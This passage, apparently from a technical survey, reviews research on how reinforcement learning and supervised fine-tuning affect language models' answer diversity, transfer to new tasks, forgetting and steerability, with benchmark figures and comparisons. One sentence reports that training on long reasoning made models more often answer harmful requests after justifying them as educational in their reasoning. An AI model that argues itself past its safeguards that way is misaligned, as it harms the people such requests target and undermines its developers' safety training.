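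*Distribution matching* depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for producing answers that the target distribution considers unlikely, so the model can do well by covering only one good answer. Forward KL penalizes it for missing answers that the target considers likely. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates forward KL within each group by giving every rollout a target share proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$ and penalizing the squared difference between this share and the model's relative preference. With two correct and two wrong rollouts and an $\alpha$ of 1, the targets are 37% for each correct one and 13% for each wrong one.

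This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% with GRPO to 44.5%. On optimization problems such as finding short routes, average solution quality, measured relative to a reference solution, rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. Li, Li and colleagues take the better solutions as a sign of wider exploration, but neither result measures how many different solutions the model can produce. Their model also had lower entropy than the GRPO model, so the results are better evidence of improved accuracy than of preserved variety.

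### Replaying answers before they disappear

Reweighting can't help once a method has dropped out of the rollouts. Li, Galhotra and Cardie therefore save correct answers from the base model and return to them during training:

1. The base model writes 128 answers to each question, and the method keeps up to three correct ones whose embeddings are far apart.
2. During GRPO, the method compares the current model's probabilities for a saved answer with the base model's.
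3. If the answer's tokens have become less likely on average, an extra SFT term raises them again. Each token's weight is the fraction of its original probability that it has lost, or zero if it has gained.

For example, a token whose probability has fallen from 50% to 25% gets a weight of 0.5, while one whose probability has fallen from 50% to 5% gets 0.9.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this adaptive replay raised average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.9% with GRPO to 41.2%, and pass@8 from 60.2% to 61.1%. About half of the pass@1 gain comes from AMC 2023, where the ten-point difference amounts to only four problems. For the 0.5B model, adaptive replay and GRPO gave almost the same pass@1. Replay recovered about two fifths of the variety in equations that the 1.5B model had lost under GRPO. Constantly replaying the saved answers at full strength preserved more variety but lowered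 pass@1 to 38.5%, because the model hardly changed during training.

d'Aliberti and colleagues instead save solutions that the model discovers during training. They keep one example of each mode and practice all of them equally, so a method that appeared once gets as much replay as one that appeared a hundred times. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on ModeBench, this raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of modes. It also beat UCPO and the other methods they tried on both accuracy and variety, averaged over the five tasks. The comparison favors replay by mode somewhat, because ModeBench's checker supplies the mode labels it needs. Most mathematics problems have no such checker.

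Mesh Learning, the remedy from Huang and colleagues, has a stronger model suggest four methods for each training question, then adds a balancing term to support methods that are falling behind. On AIME 2026, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other algorithms. GRPO with the suggestions but no balancing term stayed at 43.3%, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gain.

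### Variety on request

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes variety optional. Its method, MoDA, trains one model to answer under six numbered roles, using instructions such as "You are role 3". A network trained on preferences scores the quality of each answer. An answer that scores high enough earns a further reward based on how much it differs from the most similar answer among the other roles. To get varied answers, a user runs the model under several roles. Without a role, the model gives one ordinary answer, which suits questions such as "When is Einstein's birthday?"

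When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 after training when given the roles. Without a role and with written reasoning turned off, its average score on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Two multiple-choice tests account for about 85% of that gain, and GSM8K rose by only 2.2 points. With reasoning on, the average rose by one point but GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 83.9%, so training for variety can still lower accuracy on some tasks even when the user doesn't ask for variety.

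The table compares the five approaches with GRPO, except for MoDA, where the first figure is for the model before training. The tests differ too much to rank the approaches.

| Method | Model and test | Accuracy on one attempt | Variety or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 34.1% → 33.9% | Pass@64: 68.4% → 73.2% |
| Inverse-probability scaling | HypoSpace, causal graphs | – | Valid answers found: 16% → 44% |
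| Distribution matching | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 42.5% → 44.5% | – |
| Adaptive replay | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, mathematics | 37.9% → 41.2% | Pass@8: 60.2% → 61.1% |
| MoDA | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 62.9% → 73.2% | Embedding distance: 0.16 → 0.42 |

### When one answer is enough

Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained, so nearly all of the lost variety came from wrong programs. The share that remained was 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

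Even a real loss of methods may not matter to someone who wants one reliable answer. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to about 80%. Doing the same for the Think model, whose answers were nearly all alike, added only 0.4 points, but that model was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt.

Narrowing does more harm when the favored answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, taking a majority vote made every model less accurate. Narrowing also hurts when the usual solution is no longer available. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers from each model, then removed an option from the task, such as one color or one ingredient. The models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer among the eight that still worked.

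## 2025 and 2026: what carries over to other tasks and what is forgotten

Although a model that has lost its alternative solutions may also struggle when the task changes, reinforcement learning often helps on tasks outside the training set. For example, a small model trained on school word problems also improved at competition mathematics. One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes so few of the model's choices that most of its other abilities stay intact. SFT changes many more, so researchers have tested this explanation mainly by comparing the two methods.

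### The same task under new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

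Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal amounts of computation. The table gives accuracy under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures measure accuracy on single steps, not whole routes. With text input, the starting model already got 81% of steps right under the new rule, so the largest effect in the table is the loss of this ability under SFT, which reinforcement learning avoided. In the card game, the gains from reinforcement learning were small and depended on a program that checked each answer and let the model revise it. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 0.5 points with one check per problem and by 6 points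 with ten.

Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting point. Every run on the card game failed without any SFT because the model's replies were too disorganized to score. Reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

### Instructions that never varied

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card-game experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on direct answers, both models solved more than 90% of the Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt gave the four moves new names.

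To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a version in which the prompt specified numbers for the moves but only the original words "up", "down", "left" and "right" worked. The models solved at least 90% of these puzzles, so they could still solve Sokoban but were ignoring the instruction about which symbols to use, which had never varied in training. When the researchers used random words for the moves in each training example, success with unfamiliar symbols rose from zero to about 85%.

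Varied prompts helped much less on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where accuracy was only 6–7%. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised accuracy to 89% for both models, compared with 80% and 76% for reinforcement learning. But the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that SFT alone could have achieved the same result.

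### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer to tasks that differ more from the training task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either GRPO or SFT. The SFT versions learned from correct answers by Qwen3-32B, one from answers with long reasoning and the other from answers without it. Each number below is an average over four tests.

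| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The paper reports an average of 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four underlying scores average 51.0%. Some of the drops in score after SFT may be due to answer formatting. On HaluEval, which asks yes-or-no questions about invented facts, the long-reasoning model fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of its replies probably didn't count as answers.

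Huan and colleagues then compared the models token by token. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT without long reasoning. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, it was 0.019 and 0.283. They also checked where the base model ranked each token the trained models wrote. The average rank differed by 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 after SFT.

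In one mathematics answer, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning, compared with 390 after SFT with long reasoning. In a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. These counts aren't adjusted for length, and the SFT model repeatedly used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" even in the email task.

The two methods also learned from different text, so this evidence shows only that smaller changes and better transfer occurred together. Another measurement fits less well with the explanation that smaller changes improve transfer. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the model's internal activations shifted by an average of 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after SFT with long reasoning, yet the scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The other SFT model's activations shifted by 113.7, but it scored 29.0%, higher than the SFT model trained with long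 reasoning.

### Longer and larger supervised training

SFT's poor transfer also depends on when training stops. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics answers with long reasoning. After one epoch, they too found weak transfer. But over eight epochs, scores on many other tasks first fell, then rose above the base model's. By the end, the LiveCodeBench score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and the IFEval score from 64.2% to 68.9%.

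Scores also depended on the data, falling to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench and 52.8% on IFEval with lower-quality solutions from the NuminaMath dataset. Training on long reasoning also made the models less safe. They more often answered harmful requests after justifying them in their reasoning, for example as educational.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) that earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. In their GRPO runs, Qwen2.5-7B learned from eight rollouts per mathematics question, whereas SFT usually learns from one correct answer. GRPO raised the average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8% to 43.8%, and SFT with one answer per question did worse. When they gave SFT as many answers as GRPO had used, about 138,000 including 98,000 wrong ones, it performed about as well as GRPO.

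SFT did better than GRPO when 90% of its training answers came from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. As in the card game, the best supervised data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Some scores are hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions usually have ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1%, well below what random guessing would score.

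Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138 in total. Models trained on more answers per question used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. If these methods help on new subjects, training that removes them could hurt transfer even when accuracy on the original task stays high.

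### How far the model moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made a more specific claim about forgetting, meaning the loss of abilities a model had before the new training. They argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it finds solutions close to the base model. They measured the distance as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

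where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards. The measure uses only prompts from the new task, so nobody needs to list the abilities that might be lost.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost almost no performance on these benchmarks, while the SFT models had lost a great deal, especially after training on mathematics.

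To run many more variations, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and measured how well it still recognized clothing. The network answered with a digit, and any digit with the right parity was accepted. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

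Training on a model's own answers tends to keep it close to the original model because the training starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose that, given a 4, the network assigns a probability of 50% to "4", 10% to "2" and 40% to odd digits. The table uses $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ to compare three ways the network could always be right.

| Policy after training | Probability of "4" | Probability of "2" | Divergence |
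|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers filtered out | 83% | 17% | 0.51 |
| Always "4" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always "2" | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

SFT labels might require the last policy, while reinforcement learning would usually end up near one of the first two. A model can therefore stay fairly close to its base model and still lose all its variety if it settles on an answer that was already common.

According to the paper's theorem, policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to the closest policy that is always correct. The theorem measures closeness using the direction of KL in this table, which predicted forgetting slightly less well than the other direction (93%). In practice, sampling tends to favor the common answer, so training may not reach the closest policy.

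### Testing closeness as a cause

To test whether staying close to the original network prevents forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the distance directly. In the digit task, they computed the labels that were closest to the network's original predictions while always being correct. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the best causal evidence, because only the labels differed from ordinary SFT, but it comes from a tiny image classifier.

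In language models, SFT on answers from a GRPO-trained model caused about as little forgetting as GRPO itself. Among four methods compared on the chemistry questions, the two that trained on the model's current answers caused less forgetting than the two that trained on fixed answers, whether or not the method also used wrong answers. These experiments show that the choice of training answers affects forgetting, but the answers could differ in more ways than their distance from the base model.

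Lin and colleagues instead penalized SFT for moving the model away from its starting point. On Sokoban, their strongest KL penalty raised Llama's success with random symbols from zero to 77%, but lowered its success with the original commands from 92% to 78%. The same penalty did not help Qwen with random symbols, but a penalty on parameter changes raised its success from zero to 23%, again with some loss on the original task. In the card game, the strongest penalties mostly prevented the models from learning. Staying close to the starting model can therefore help, but varied prompts worked better.

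Other studies found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and some of its models moved further but forgot less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence.

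None of these experiments tests whether it helps to change the model's probabilities at only a few token positions. An average divergence of 0.05 could come from a divergence of 1 at 5% of positions and none elsewhere, or from 0.05 at every position. Distinguishing these cases would require varying the number of changed positions while holding the total divergence fixed. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that training on only the highest-entropy tokens in mathematics also improved performance on programming, but that method only limits which tokens contribute to the update, and the update can still change probabilities at any position.

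Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, which removed the sparsity in parameter updates that bfloat16 rounding had produced. The models performed identically, so the benefits of reinforcement learning in these experiments didn't depend on leaving most parameters unchanged.

### Finding new paths, then losing them

A method that stays close to the base model can still find answers missing from its supervised examples. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a one-layer language model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points joined by one-way links. They first trained the model on ten random routes for each training pair of points, then tested it on pairs it had never seen.

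They prove that, in an idealized version of this task, SFT reproduces the frequencies in its examples. If ten examples share a destination and current point, and eight go next to A and two to B, the model learns to choose A with 80% probability and B with 20%. If no example has a particular combination of destination and current point, SFT doesn't determine the choice there.

With a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, each step of basic reinforcement learning is the same as SFT on the valid routes the model has just produced. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of exploration, since the model can produce valid routes that weren't in the original examples and learn from them. In the experiments, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new pairs, while further SFT on the original routes reduced it.

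The benefit didn't last. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but produced fewer and fewer different valid routes, until only one remained for each pair. As variety fell, accuracy on new pairs began to drop. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, on average, these updates never bring the model closer to an equal mix of the valid choices, even after it has stopped making mistakes.

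A KL penalty keeps more of the alternatives but also limits what the model can learn. In the paper's analysis, the probabilities of the next points that the model still uses follow the formula for the KL optimum given earlier, with the chance of completing a valid route in place of the reward. Suppose the base model gives the only correct next point a probability of 1%. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, this can rise to 99.6%, but with a $\beta$ of 0.5 it rises only to 6.9%. In the experiments, stronger penalties preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy. A penalty is therefore most useful when the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

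### Harder to steer

Training can also reduce a model's ability to give a different kind of answer when a user asks for one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this with questions about everyday decisions that involve opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Each question offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. The researchers trained models to favor one side, then tested them with a neutral prompt and with prompts that asked for each side in turn.

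As intended, the models soon chose the trained side almost every time with the neutral prompt, which the paper calls default collapse. But they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it, even on topics left out of the training. In free-form answers, some models could still argue for a view after they had stopped selecting it in multiple-choice questions, but this ability also declined with more training.

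Most of the failures weren't refusals. When Dierking and colleagues asked which action matched a given value, the models usually failed on the same questions. They then fine-tuned the final Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions like these. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to more than 90% after a few updates, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This suggests that the ability could be recovered, although the recognition and steering prompts were worded so similarly that practice on recognition may have directly helped with steering.

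Methods other than reinforcement learning caused the same losses. The losses appeared after SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and after DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, as well as after RLHF on Llama-3.1. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the losses worse. The RLHF runs calculated the expected reward exactly over the available answers instead of sampling rollouts, so chance in sampling can't explain why the other side disappeared. Dierking and colleagues attribute the losses to strong training towards one side, whichever method is used.

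None of the runs used RLVR. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't favor either side of a cultural disagreement, so it might not have the same effect. For training that involves values, Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target mix of views and penalizing the model for departing from it. In two preliminary tests with an 8B Llama model, the penalty brought the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the model still learned to favor the rewarded side of another value.
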